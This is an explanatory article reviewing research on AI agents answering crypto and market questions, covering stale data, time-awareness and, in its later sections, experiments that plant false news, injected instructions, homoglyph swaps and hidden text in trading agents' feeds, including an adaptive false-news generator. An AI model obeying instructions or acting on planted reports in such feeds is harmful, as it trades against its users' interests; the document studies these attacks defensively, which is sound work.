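The experiment can't show this, because nobody planted false pages or checked which of the retrieved pages were false, let alone which were written to mislead. A wrong answer may come from a scammer's post, an honest but outdated article, a misread table or a bad calculation. The old blog posts about Pump.fun may well have been correct when they were published.

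The results by category also suggest other causes. Tools helped most on questions about the ledger and about trends, yet these questions remained the hardest. An agent that gets a ledger question wrong may have relied on a bad website, or queried the ledger and misinterpreted the result. Dai and colleagues attribute the better results on more obscure subjects to scammers having less reason to lie about them. They didn't measure this, and it isn't obviously true, since organizers of pump-and-dump schemes prefer little-traded tokens.

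CAIA shows that agents in 2025 often failed to go to the source that had the answer. This would leave them exposed to deception, but how often they were actually deceived is unknown. To test that directly, researchers would have to give an agent the same question with and without a misleading page.

The paper also has a conflict of interest. Three of its four authors were at Surf AI, which sells a crypto research assistant for $15 to $399 a month (Garcia, 2025, *Surf, an AI platform just for crypto, raises $15 million*) and so had a commercial reason to want a test on which general-purpose models do badly. Surf then advertised in a press release that its own model beat competitors on CAIA by a factor of four. Those competitors can't include GPT-5, which had the best result in the paper, because four times its score would be 270% with tools and 110% without. A factor of four is possible only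 against much weaker results, such as GPT-4o's 16.9% without tools. The conflict doesn't make the published scores wrong, and the researchers released their questions for others to check.

### What changes when the question names its source

CAIA's questions refer to fixed moments, so a model trained later may have seen the answers. CryptoBench, by Guo and colleagues, addresses this with 50 new questions a month. Experts prepare them from templates in which they can change the token, wallet address and dates. One expert writes each question and its answer, another tries to answer it without seeing the solution, and a third settles any disagreement.

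The questions are of four types:

- **Simple retrieval** asks for one fact, such as a day's trading volume for one pair of tokens on Uniswap's own analytics page.
- **Complex retrieval** asks for several related facts, such as the vote counts for the last five proposals at the lending service Aave.
- **Simple prediction** asks for a single inference. If early investors are about to receive 10% of a token's supply, is its price more likely to rise or fall?
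- **Complex prediction** asks the agent to combine evidence into a forecast, such as how often a wallet will buy and sell next week, given its trades over the past seven days.

In CryptoBench, an LLM judge compares each response with the reference answer. It gives 3 points for a correct answer, 2 for one with minor errors, 1 for a wrong answer that includes some relevant information, and 0 for a useless or missing one. Fast-moving figures within the 5% tolerance count as correct. The final score is the points earned divided by the maximum, so it isn't the share of questions the agent got right. An agent whose four answers earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points gets 6 out of 12, or 50%, with only one fully correct answer.

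In the round from October 12 to November 11, 2025, Grok-4 came first with 44.0% when the researchers used it through its own website, followed by GPT-5 with 30.0%. Grok-4 scored only 22.7% through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models. So the software around a model, including how it searches, can matter as much as the choice of model.

Guo and colleagues also ran the models inside SmolAgent, an open-source agent framework. Grok-4 led with 28.0%, followed by Grok-4 Fast with 22.7% and Qwen3-Max with 21.3%. GPT-5 fell from second place, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from below 13% to 18.7%. Some of these changes may be noise, since the fifty questions are worth only 150 points and Grok-4's improvement from 22.7% to 28.0% is a gain of eight points.

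GPT-5's results without the framework fell from 58.8% on simple retrieval to less than 7% on complex prediction. Guo and colleagues conclude that many leading models can find facts but can't reason from them. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 17 simple retrieval questions, 17 complex retrieval questions, 6 simple predictions and 10 complex ones. If so, GPT-5 earned 2 of the 30 points for complex prediction, a very low score but on only ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on prediction (16.7%) than on retrieval (10.8%). Some of the forecasts would also be hard for anyone, such as a sample question about which three cryptocurrencies will see the most liquidations (forced closures of traders' positions) in the next 24 hours.

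CryptoBench's questions name the source whenever possible, which is its most important design choice for dealing with misleading sources. A question might ask for a number "according to CoinGecko's API", for example, so the judge has a single correct answer. If no source were named, an agent asked for the total value locked on Ethereum could defend any of several very different published totals.

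But when a question names the source, the agent doesn't have to find and choose one. Suppose a user asks how much money people have deposited in a lending service. The agent has to know that a dashboard exists, find the real one, and prefer it to a blog post or a promoter's thread. If the user instead asks what the service's official dashboard shows, the agent only has to reach the page and read it. Someone trying to steer the agent to a bad page is then much less likely to succeed. CryptoBench scores therefore probably overstate how well agents do when users simply ask whether a token is worth buying.

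Agents sometimes ignored the source named in the question. One question asked for a forecast of the top three trending tokens on the site gmgn.ai. The agent cited GeckoTerminal instead, and none of the three tokens it gave was in the reference answer. In another case, an agent was asked for the current total value locked in a large DeFi service and took the figure from a three-month-old blog post. Agents also made mistakes after finding the right data. One that was comparing the monthly returns of bitcoin and the cryptocurrency SOL retrieved both figures correctly, then wrongly concluded that they were identical.

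### Open questions and long answers

Users often ask questions that have no single correct answer. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) built *CryptoAnalystBench* from 198 questions that users had asked a working crypto assistant, including "Why is $aster going up?" and one about whether large holders of ETH were buying that day. They criticize CAIA for being tied to the market of 2025. Their own questions stay meaningful as the market changes, but they have no answer key.

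The researchers gave five models web search and crypto data services and had them write full reports. An LLM judge scored the reports from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and the averages were high, between 7.25 and 9.58. Human experts agreed with the judge only weakly, so the researchers looked for specific kinds of failure and found seven. The table shows how often each appeared in reports by GPT-5.2 and Qwen 235B, which had the most trouble with old data and conflicting sources.

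| Failure | Example | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or undated information | Price changes from an old search result | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Conflicting sources left unresolved | Two record prices for one token | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| Missing risk or mechanism | No warning that influencers may be paid to promote tokens | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| Partial or misframed answer | Only some of the coins at record highs | 10.6% | 12.6% |
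| Contradictory claims | A chart pattern described as the reverse of what the source said | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Shallow synthesis | A bare list of influencers | 0% | 0% |
| Overconfident prediction | An exact price forecast with no range | 0% | 1.0% |

Unresolved conflicts between sources are especially relevant here. In one case, an agent reported a record price of $0.195 for a token, although another of its tools had returned $0.1812. The disagreement showed that at least one source was wrong, but the agent didn't mention it in its report. The missing warning about influencers matters for a similar reason, because readers of such a list need to know about undisclosed payment.

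These rates are rough because another LLM did the classifying. It matched human labels 93.45% of the time, but high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the failures are rare. If 6% of reports contain a certain failure, a program that never flagged it would be right 94% of the time.

Eswaran and colleagues also found that only 1% to 6% of the factual claims in the reports lacked support in the material the agent had retrieved. This suggests that the agents rarely invented claims, but they may still have repeated false ones, because the check compares each claim with the retrieved pages without verifying the pages themselves. If an agent copies a false partnership announcement from a scammer's website, the claim counts as supported.

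The researchers then tried to improve the reports by telling the agents to put figures from data services ahead of search results, giving them more information about dates, and adding instructions for particular tasks. Stronger models produced deeper and more relevant reports, while weaker ones got worse on several measures, perhaps because the extra instructions overloaded them. The published comparison covers the three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the preference for data services helped.

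### Newer models, and the ledger without the web

CAIA and CryptoBench tested models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Newer evidence comes from different tests, so it doesn't directly show how much agents have improved.

In *TraderBench* (March 2026), models still differed more in finding data than in reasoning about it. Knowledge retrieval scores ranged from 9.3 to 61.6, and analytical reasoning scores from 68.7 to 94.8. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 64.3, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the best at retrieval. The main results rest on only 42 tasks, but they are consistent with CAIA's finding that retrieval was a bigger obstacle than reasoning.

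An agent that reads the ledger directly still has to interpret it. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 24 real cases of crypto crime and about 5 million recorded transfers. The agent starts from a few known transfers and must trace where the money came from and where it went. It can query the ledger but has no search engine, so unreliable websites can't mislead it.

GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than any in CAIA, did well on most cases. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted were ones that earlier investigators had linked to the case, and it found 59.7% of all such transfers. In the Vulcan Forged case, it found 712 of the 1,090 transfers it should have found and submitted no incorrect ones.

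The agent failed in two different ways that the averages don't show. In the Bitpoint case, it found 49 of the 52 relevant transfers but also submitted 599 irrelevant ones. In the three largest cases, what it submitted was usually right, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers. The largest case has 431,719 relevant transfers, and the agent had only 50 rounds of queries, so the low share it found partly reflects the limits of the test.

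An agent can leave information it has read out of its answer. On the theft from the exchange Bybit, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each saw about 2% of the relevant transfers. Astra's final answer included about half of the transfers it had seen, and Sol's included less than 5%.

AMLBench also comes closer than CAIA to testing deception, although its records are old and don't change while the agent works. The thieves moved money through many accounts and currencies to hide where it went, and the researchers know from earlier investigations which transfers belonged to the trail. In the Vulcan Forged case, Fu and colleagues found that the agent left out some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it could no longer confirm the connection. The thieves' tactic did not lead the agent to accuse the wrong accounts.

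## Tests of stale data, changing answers and slow decisions

An agent can get a price wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The page it reads may be hours old. The price may change after the agent looks it up but before it finishes the task. Or the agent may take so long to think that a sensible decision comes too late to be useful. Researchers test these problems separately, partly because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, looking up a price again just before trading guards against old data but delays the trade.

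### Old pages

Earlier benchmarks such as FreshQA (2024) tested whether a model's answers were up to date, and newer work also looks at where outdated information comes from. Guo and colleagues examined wrong answers in CryptoBench and found that agents relied on cached data (copies saved earlier) in fast-moving markets and chose outdated but easy-to-read articles instead of live dashboards. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and the agent isn't always at fault, because separate software fetches the pages it reads.

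In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested AI search services between September and November 2026. They put up web pages containing secret codes, asked the services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service gave updated answers from about 30 minutes after the change, while those of Anthropic and xAI could give the old version for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

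In a second test, the researchers asked for public numbers that only go up, such as the number of the latest Ethereum block, so they could tell exactly how old a copy was. They repeated the questions every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so an eleven-hour delay is about 3,300 blocks.

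A stronger model from the same company wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the services at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused saved pages across models and customers. An agent that queries a price feed directly avoids these copies, but one that reads the same price on a web page may not. No service showed users a page's age, so they can't tell a saved copy from a fresh one. Anthropic does report the retrieval time to developers and lets them request a fresh copy.

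The same three services also failed to read text that a page adds by running a script in the browser, as many sites do. If a dashboard displays its figures this way, the services can't read them, even from a recent copy of the page. This may be one reason agents fall back on old articles.

How much an old copy matters depends on how quickly the page changes. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimated this by downloading pages again after about an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. It estimated that half of the pages on fast-changing topics change within about 3 hours, compared with 15 hours for medium topics and 16 days for slow ones. If pages change at a constant rate, a one-hour-old copy of a fast-changing page has a 79% chance of still matching the live page, and an eleven-hour-old copy has an 8% chance. These figures include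 any change in the main text, so the fact an agent needs may stay correct for longer. The paper also gives 30 seconds for "real-time" topics, but this was not really measured, because the first repeat download came after about an hour.

### Noticing that time has passed

An agent with a live data source still has to decide when to check it again. Suppose a user asks for a token's price at 10:00 and returns at 10:20 to ask whether to buy. The 10:00 price is still in the conversation, and the agent may treat it as current.

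In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations of this kind, on subjects from archives to stock markets. They varied the delay before the last question and asked people whether the agent should look the information up again. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed.

The score averages two rates: how often a model looked again when people thought it should, and how often it did not look again when they thought it unnecessary. A model that always looked again would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%, the same as guessing. None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%.

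Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not they needed to. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time. Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time hardly helped. Detailed rules with examples substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Extra training on such cases greatly improved small open models. The models tested are now old. The score measures agreement with people, not financial harm, and it penalizes a needless lookup as much as a missed one, although a missed one will often cost more in a volatile market.

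An agent can notice the time and still ignore it, so *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) checks separately whether an agent consults a clock after a pause, whether its reasoning recognizes that a scheduled event has passed, and whether its final advice still treats the event as upcoming. For example, a crypto agent's final advice might warn that early investors are about to receive tokens they received yesterday.

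### When the answer changes during the task

In most agent benchmarks, time advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) points out that this is true of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which runs on the ARE platform, keeps the clock moving while the agent thinks. It gives agents a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she later suggests a different time.

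The best score on Gaia2's tasks that require adapting to changes was 42.1%, by Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 40.4%, compared with 79.6% on tasks that only involved finding information. Grok 4 dropped from 57.5% on finding information to 4.4% on adapting to changes. Gaia2 alerts agents to important events, so these tasks mainly test whether an agent responds correctly once it is told of a change. In a market, an agent relying on a price from ten minutes ago may get no such alert.

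*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark of 227 tasks, each with a change that breaks the agent's original plan. For example, prices may shift while the agent is trying to buy the cheapest flight. The change happens when the task reaches a certain state, not after a set time, so slow thinking isn't penalized. In some tasks the change makes success impossible, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user.

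Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 35.39%. Even when models had eight attempts and any success counted, the best result stayed below 50%. Four models also attempted versions of the tasks without the changes. All four did better, and their ranking was substantially different, so the best model in a static environment may not be the best in a changing one.

Agents often continued with the old plan, repeating nearly the same request instead of checking what had changed. A trading agent that did this might keep resubmitting a rejected order at an old price. Other agents noticed a problem but misjudged its cause, or changed their plan without checking that the new one had worked. Training on examples without these mistakes, followed by practice on changing tasks, raised a small model's score from 10.57% to 27.17%. This suggests that the poor results are partly due to a lack of relevant training.

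### Deciding too late

Gaia2 also includes tasks with deadlines, such as ordering a cab if no colleague replies within three minutes. GPT-5 got worse at these as it reasoned more, while getting much better at ordinary tasks that required a series of actions:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Ordinary action tasks | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

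Froger and colleagues then repeated the deadline tasks without counting the model's response time. GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks, but not before the deadline.

Games allow finer control over time pressure. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on three games that advanced after the agent had generated a set number of tokens (pieces of text). An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with the most time and 0.05 with the least. A quick agent kept up with the pace, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complex. The researchers then ran both agents at once and let the quick one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Together, they scored 0.58 at the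 fastest pace and 0.50 in the hardest games.

*Agentic Trading* (2026) describes a similar design for markets, in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. This design protects against false information only if the fast model classifies a suspicious report as difficult, and a well-written fake may look routine.

Training can also help. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on games that waited for its moves, and it lost at least 97% of its reward when the games ran fast. They then trained the same kind of model on games that kept moving, gradually increasing the pace and inserting new observations while it was still reasoning. That version lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one.

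The new observations helped most when the agent had time to consider them. In the game Snake, adding them raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at a moderate pace, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at the fastest. A faster data feed may likewise do little for a trading agent that has no time to think about the data.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of speed in simulated trading. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also compressed the models by storing these numbers less precisely, which makes a model faster but can make it less accurate. All agents saw the same opportunities, and the simulator gave better prices to those that responded sooner.

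| Model | Compression | Response time | Simulated return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | None | 1.30 seconds | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | Moderate | 0.80 seconds | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | Slightly stronger | 0.71 seconds | 26.52% |
| 14 billion | Strong | 0.62 seconds | 12.93% |
| 7 billion | None | 0.62 seconds | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | Moderate | 0.39 seconds | −12.94% |

Compressing the larger model made it faster, which helped until the compression damaged its decisions. The smaller model was faster but lost money, and it lost more when compression made it even faster.

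The returns are weak evidence about real trading. They come from two stocks on a single day, August 5, 2024, and the researchers chose the formula that penalizes slow responses. They also picked the best level of compression using the same data they reported results on.

### Acting at once or checking first

An invented example shows when a check is worth the delay. A report appears that should push up a token's price, and the chance that it is true is 70%. If the agent buys at once, it gains 2% if the report is true and loses 3% if it is false. On average it gains

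0.7 × 2% − 0.3 × 3% = 0.5%.

The agent could instead spend a minute on a check that catches 90% of false reports. It would then buy on only a tenth of the false ones, or 3% of all reports. Meanwhile, other traders are buying, so less of the gain from a true report is left:

- If the gain has fallen to 1%, checking earns 0.7 × 1% − 0.03 × 3% = 0.61% on average, which is better than acting at once.
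- If it has fallen to 0.5%, checking earns 0.7 × 0.5% − 0.03 × 3% = 0.26%, which is worse.

Checking first and acting at once are equally good when about 0.84% is left, assuming the check never rejects a true report. If it rejected a fifth of true reports, checking would earn only 0.47% in the first case, and acting at once would be slightly better. A check can reject a true report if the search service returns an old page. An hour-old copy of a company's news page won't include an announcement from a minute ago, so the agent may conclude that the report is false.

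An attacker benefits from urgency because it makes checking a report seem not worth the delay. If a fake report convinces the agent that most of the opportunity will be gone in a minute, the agent will calculate that it should act at once. It expects to gain 0.5% on average, but it will lose 3% on this trade because the report is fake. The attacker, who may be selling to the agent, only needs the agent to believe the report until the order goes through.

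The agent may also be wrong that 70% of reports are true. If attackers send so many fakes that only half are true, acting at once loses 0.5% on average, while checking still earns 0.1%, even when the gain has fallen to 0.5%. An agent that estimated the odds when fakes were rarer would keep skipping a check that had become worthwhile.

### Making a changing test repeatable

The total value locked in a DeFi service can change every hour, so a question about it can have different correct answers for agents tested on different days. CAIA addresses this by tying each question to a timestamp or block number. This works less well for figures that a company calculates, since the company may revise them, as CoinGecko did with its historical prices.

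Tying a question to a fixed moment also removes most of the difficulty with old data. If a question asks for a balance at a block from last month, an answer saved last week is as good as a live one. Scores on the CAIA questions tied to a date are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would notice an old price. Dai and colleagues plan to keep the test current by retiring outdated questions and adding new ones.

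For live questions, *TOBench* (2026) recommends grading soon after the agent finishes, before outside changes make the reference answer wrong. CryptoBench's 5% tolerance allows for small movements, but it can also hide the use of old data, because yesterday's figure may be close enough to count as correct when the market is calm.

Researchers can also use a frozen archive. They save the pages, posts and prices from a certain period, then show the agent only what was available at a chosen time. They can give the same test to new models years later. Searching the live web with a date limit is easier, but later information can slip in, such as when someone edits an old page. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found the date limit of the search engine Brave fairly reliable but still needed a second filter to check the content of each page. The five other search services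 it tried had problems that included unreliable or missing date limits.

Freezing the information removes much of what makes a market difficult. Nothing changes while the agent thinks, so a slow agent does as well as a fast one. The agent's own orders don't affect the recorded prices. A scammer whose first false claim fails can't try another. Short-lived information may also be missing. For example, an archive that saves pages once an hour would probably miss the false post about a tanker escort on the US energy secretary's account, which was deleted within minutes, but would still show the fall in the oil price.

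A simulated clock can restore the time pressure, as in Gaia2 and the games. Measuring time in tokens makes the clock run the same way on any computer, but it leaves out network delays and differences in how fast models produce text. Wen and colleagues confirmed their combined agent's advantage when they ran it in real time, but they warn that their token-based scores may not compare different models fairly. A simulated clock also doesn't replace the scammer, so researchers have to plant false information themselves to test how agents handle it.

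## Experiments that plant false news in a trading agent's feed

Wang and Saxena planted false evidence and instructions in their trading agent's news. Their results, published in October 2026, cover about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. False evidence changed 62% of the agent's decisions, and injected instructions changed 14%.

Wang and Saxena ran their main agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its prompt told it to follow trends, that is, to lean towards buying when a stock's price is above its recent averages and selling when it is below them. They chose a small model because it is fast and cheap enough to run on many stocks every day. Small investors may well make the same choice, but the model is far weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

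### Why false evidence worked better than false instructions

Wang and Saxena tried five ways of misleading the agent with evidence and four kinds of injected instruction:

| What they added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
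| A claim that opinion about the stock has shifted | 50.7% |
| Instructions that claim special authority | 22.8% |
| Instructions to replace the task | 16.9% |
| Instructions to ignore trading limits | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse tools | 6.7% |

The agent had no tools, so the instructions in the last row could not work as intended. The other injected instructions changed 16% of decisions.

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's prompt. The prompt already sets out how to trade, so the model usually keeps to those rules when another instruction conflicts with them. A false report of an arrest doesn't conflict with the rules, because acting on news is part of the agent's task.

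This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The model's general training may have taught it to distrust instructions in outside text, in which case the trading rules would matter less than Wang and Saxena think. The two kinds of attack also overlap, because some of the "evidence" included the conclusion the agent should draw. This overlap can't fully explain the results, since the published example of a false fact contains no trading advice and false facts had the highest success rate.

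Random variation doesn't explain the results either, because the agent's decision never changed in the 150 runs Wang and Saxena did with nothing planted. But some of the changes they counted may have had no effect on an account. The agent owned no shares at the time, and it planned to do nothing with ten of the 15 stocks. They counted a switch from "hold" to "sell" as a success, although the prompt describes selling as a way to close an existing position.

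### What the agent was about to do

The false indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent planned to hold, but only 12% when it planned to buy. The panel that Wang and Saxena describe is favorable, so an agent about to buy already agrees with it and has little to change. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the panel can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. The 12% is therefore weak evidence that the agent resisted the panel.

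False facts changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase. The published example is bad news, which gives an agent a clear reason to cancel a planned purchase.

The same pattern appears in a second experiment, which used 22 invented events in seven categories. Good news changed more decisions than bad news in every matched pair. For example, a false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. An agent that owns nothing can respond to good news by buying, but bad news often doesn't change its decision because it has nothing to sell.

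The average success rates by category were:

- Regulation and legal action: 67%
- Management changes, insider trades and short-sellers' reports: 64%
- Takeovers, dividends and other corporate actions: 58%
- Unusual options trading and similar market signals: 54%
- Economic data: 49%
- Earnings and analysts' ratings: 46%
- Vague claims about market opinion: 26%

Success rates varied widely around these averages. Within the regulatory category, a rumor about export controls succeeded 87% of the time, while a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission succeeded 29% of the time. When an invented event changed the decision, the agent made the trade the attacker wanted in 87% of cases. In most of the other cases, the agent cancelled a purchase after bad news, which an attacker might also welcome.

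Average success also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, although the agent planned to hold both. Each stock had only one planned action in the main experiment, so comparing planned holds with planned purchases also means comparing different companies.

Telling the agent to trade only when highly confident reduced the attack's average success rate to 28%, compared with 70% under the most aggressive setting. The cautious agent ignored every false item about three stocks it planned to hold, but false items still changed 70% of its decisions on two stocks it planned to buy.

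### What made a false report convincing

False reports that the chief executive had been arrested and that the finance chief had resigned over inflated revenue each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. Wang and Saxena then reworded several false items to find out which details mattered. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the central claim stayed the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced the success rate by 60% to 80%.

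Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to apparent credibility rather than to evidence it can verify. This is a little harsh, since a report with a source usually is better evidence than a bare claim, and fresh news is more useful to a trader than old news that prices already reflect. But anyone can invent a source, and this agent had no way to check one. The drop from 100% to 0% also comes from a small test, with one stock for each false item and five runs for each wording.

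The agent usually ignored false news about companies other than the one it was trading. False news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed only 7% of decisions on six other stocks, and it changed none on four of the six. Most of the changes were in decisions on the chipmaker Nvidia, 32% of which changed. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since trouble at one large technology company can affect its suppliers. Ignoring news about other companies offers limited protection, because an attacker can name the right company.

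Adding more news didn't protect the agent from a false report. In tests on three stocks, Wang and Saxena surrounded the report with 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines, and it still changed the agent's decision in all 60 runs. However, the extra headlines only repeated 12 general comments about the market, and none contradicted the false report. In a real feed, a company might soon deny a false report of an arrest. It is unknown whether a denial would have changed the agent's decision.

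### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and on GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025. They used five stocks and ran each combination three times.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (two reports) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim about market opinion | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
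| Several invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all five attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same average, but they failed on different attacks. GPT-5 resisted false facts much better than GPT-4o but did worse on every other attack. It ignored false facts about two stocks it didn't own, though they often changed its decision on three it already held.

According to Wang and Saxena, GPT-4o resisted the false panel because it noticed that the panel conflicted with the real indicators in its prompt. They suggest that more capable models are better at catching such contradictions, while checking a false fact requires outside confirmation. GPT-5's results don't fit this explanation well, since the false panel was the most effective attack on it.

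Some of GPT-5's changes may be noise. Each attack's result covers only 15 runs, and the test with nothing planted used GPT-4o-mini at settings that make its answers very consistent. Other models vary more. Klement's *Flippin' heck* describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash read company reports and recommended buying, holding or selling each stock. When the researchers asked again with the same material, about one recommendation in ten changed.

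Models from companies other than OpenAI have the same weakness. Wang and Saxena also placed 12 of their most effective false items among ordinary headlines on three stocks. These changed 46% of decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They had picked items that worked well on their main agent, so the rates don't apply to a typical false headline.

### What the false news did to the account

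A changed decision doesn't always cost the victim money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, each with an account that held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item made little difference, leaving the account on average $30 richer after false good news and $125 richer after false bad news.

Repeating the attack every day had larger effects:

- False good news left the account $1,309 richer on average. Most of this came from Micron, where the gain was $4,904. The account that traded Apple lost $698 compared with the undisturbed agent.
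- False bad news left it $309 poorer on average, mainly because the agent missed gains on stocks that rose.

False good news also made the account riskier. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a high point to a later low, grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. False bad news reduced the drawdown by 4.1 points because the agent spent more time out of the market.

The attacker therefore controlled the trades, but whether the victim gained or lost depended on the market. Each false good-news item led the agent to place a buy order of about $16,000, most of its available money. A seller could profit from such orders, but only with their own shares or capital. One account of this size would barely move a large company's share price. Wang and Saxena warn that many agents might react to the same post at once, but they didn't simulate this, and they don't know how many agents read the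 same feeds.

### Altered headlines on a single day

In a study published in January 2026, Rizvani and colleagues measured financial results directly. In their system, a language model matches each headline to a company and scores the headline's tone from −1 to 1, but it doesn't choose the trades. A formula averages the scores over a week, combines the average with a price forecast from another program, and buys or sells when the result crosses a threshold.

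The researchers altered headlines in two ways that a human reader wouldn't notice. In one, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the model failed to recognize the company. In the other, they added negative text that a web browser doesn't display but a program can still read. Either change requires control over the headline, which a dishonest editor might have but Wang and Saxena's attacker doesn't.

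The system traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. With unaltered news and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, it returned 19.22%. The researchers then altered one company's headlines on one day, replayed the whole period, and repeated this for every company and day with news.

| | Swapped letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99% | 66% |
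| Average change in 14-month return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on February 28, 2024, would have cut the return to about 1.5%. The paper's abstract calls this a loss of annual return, but the figure covers 14 months.

One day can matter this much because a changed trade leaves the system with different holdings and cash, which affects its later trades. The worst case came near the beginning of the test, when differences had the most time to build up. It was also partly luck, since swapping letters in Nvidia's headlines one day later would have raised the final return by 4.58 points. An attacker could not have known which day would do the most damage, so the average is a better guide to the threat than the worst case.

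Swapping the letters had the same effect as losing a company's news for a day. An ordinary outage at a news provider would probably have caused similar losses, so the losses reflect the system's fragility as well as the attack's effectiveness.

Swapping letters in the headlines affected OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 less than FinBERT. The final return moved up or down by an average of 0.5 points for o3, 2.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.46 points for FinBERT. The older model, o3, matched 88% of the altered headlines to the right company, while GPT-5 matched 50%.

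The attack is technically plausible. Rizvani and colleagues checked four popular web-scraping programs and found that three kept the hidden text and none corrected the swapped letters. Ordinary software can correct known swaps before the model reads the headline, but it can't correct a false claim written in ordinary text.

### False news that adapts to the agent

Wang and Saxena wrote their false items in advance and never revised them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, built a program that changes its approach according to what has worked before. It starts with a real news article and makes a small change of one of these kinds:

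- Reversing a rise or fall, or good and bad news.
- Changing an important number.
- Making the tone more optimistic or more cautious.
- Giving a different cause for the same event.
- Attaching figures from another period to the stated date.
- Replacing a financial measure with a similar one, such as revenue with profit.
- Attributing the news to a related company or product.

Software then checks that the result resembles the original and is hard to identify as false. If it is too easy to spot, the software rewrites it in a journalistic or academic style.

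The program is more likely to choose methods that have changed the agent's decisions in earlier rounds. Each method has a weight of 1 + αh, where h is the number of times it has worked and α sets how much past success counts. The chance of choosing a method is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If α is 1 and one of three methods has worked three times and the others never have, the weights are 4, 1 and 1. The program then chooses the successful method two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time.

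Liu and colleagues tested this on an agent trading Bitcoin, using 60 days of data from March and April 2023. The agent had a memory and searched a collection of real and false articles each day. The researchers compared their program with three existing methods for producing misleading text. The published success rates correspond to the following numbers of days:

| Source of false news | Share of retrieved items that were false | Days with a changed decision | Agent's return |
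|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +23.50% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 9 of 60 | +39.86% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 10 of 60 | +52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 13 of 60 | +44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 16 of 60 | +22.27% |

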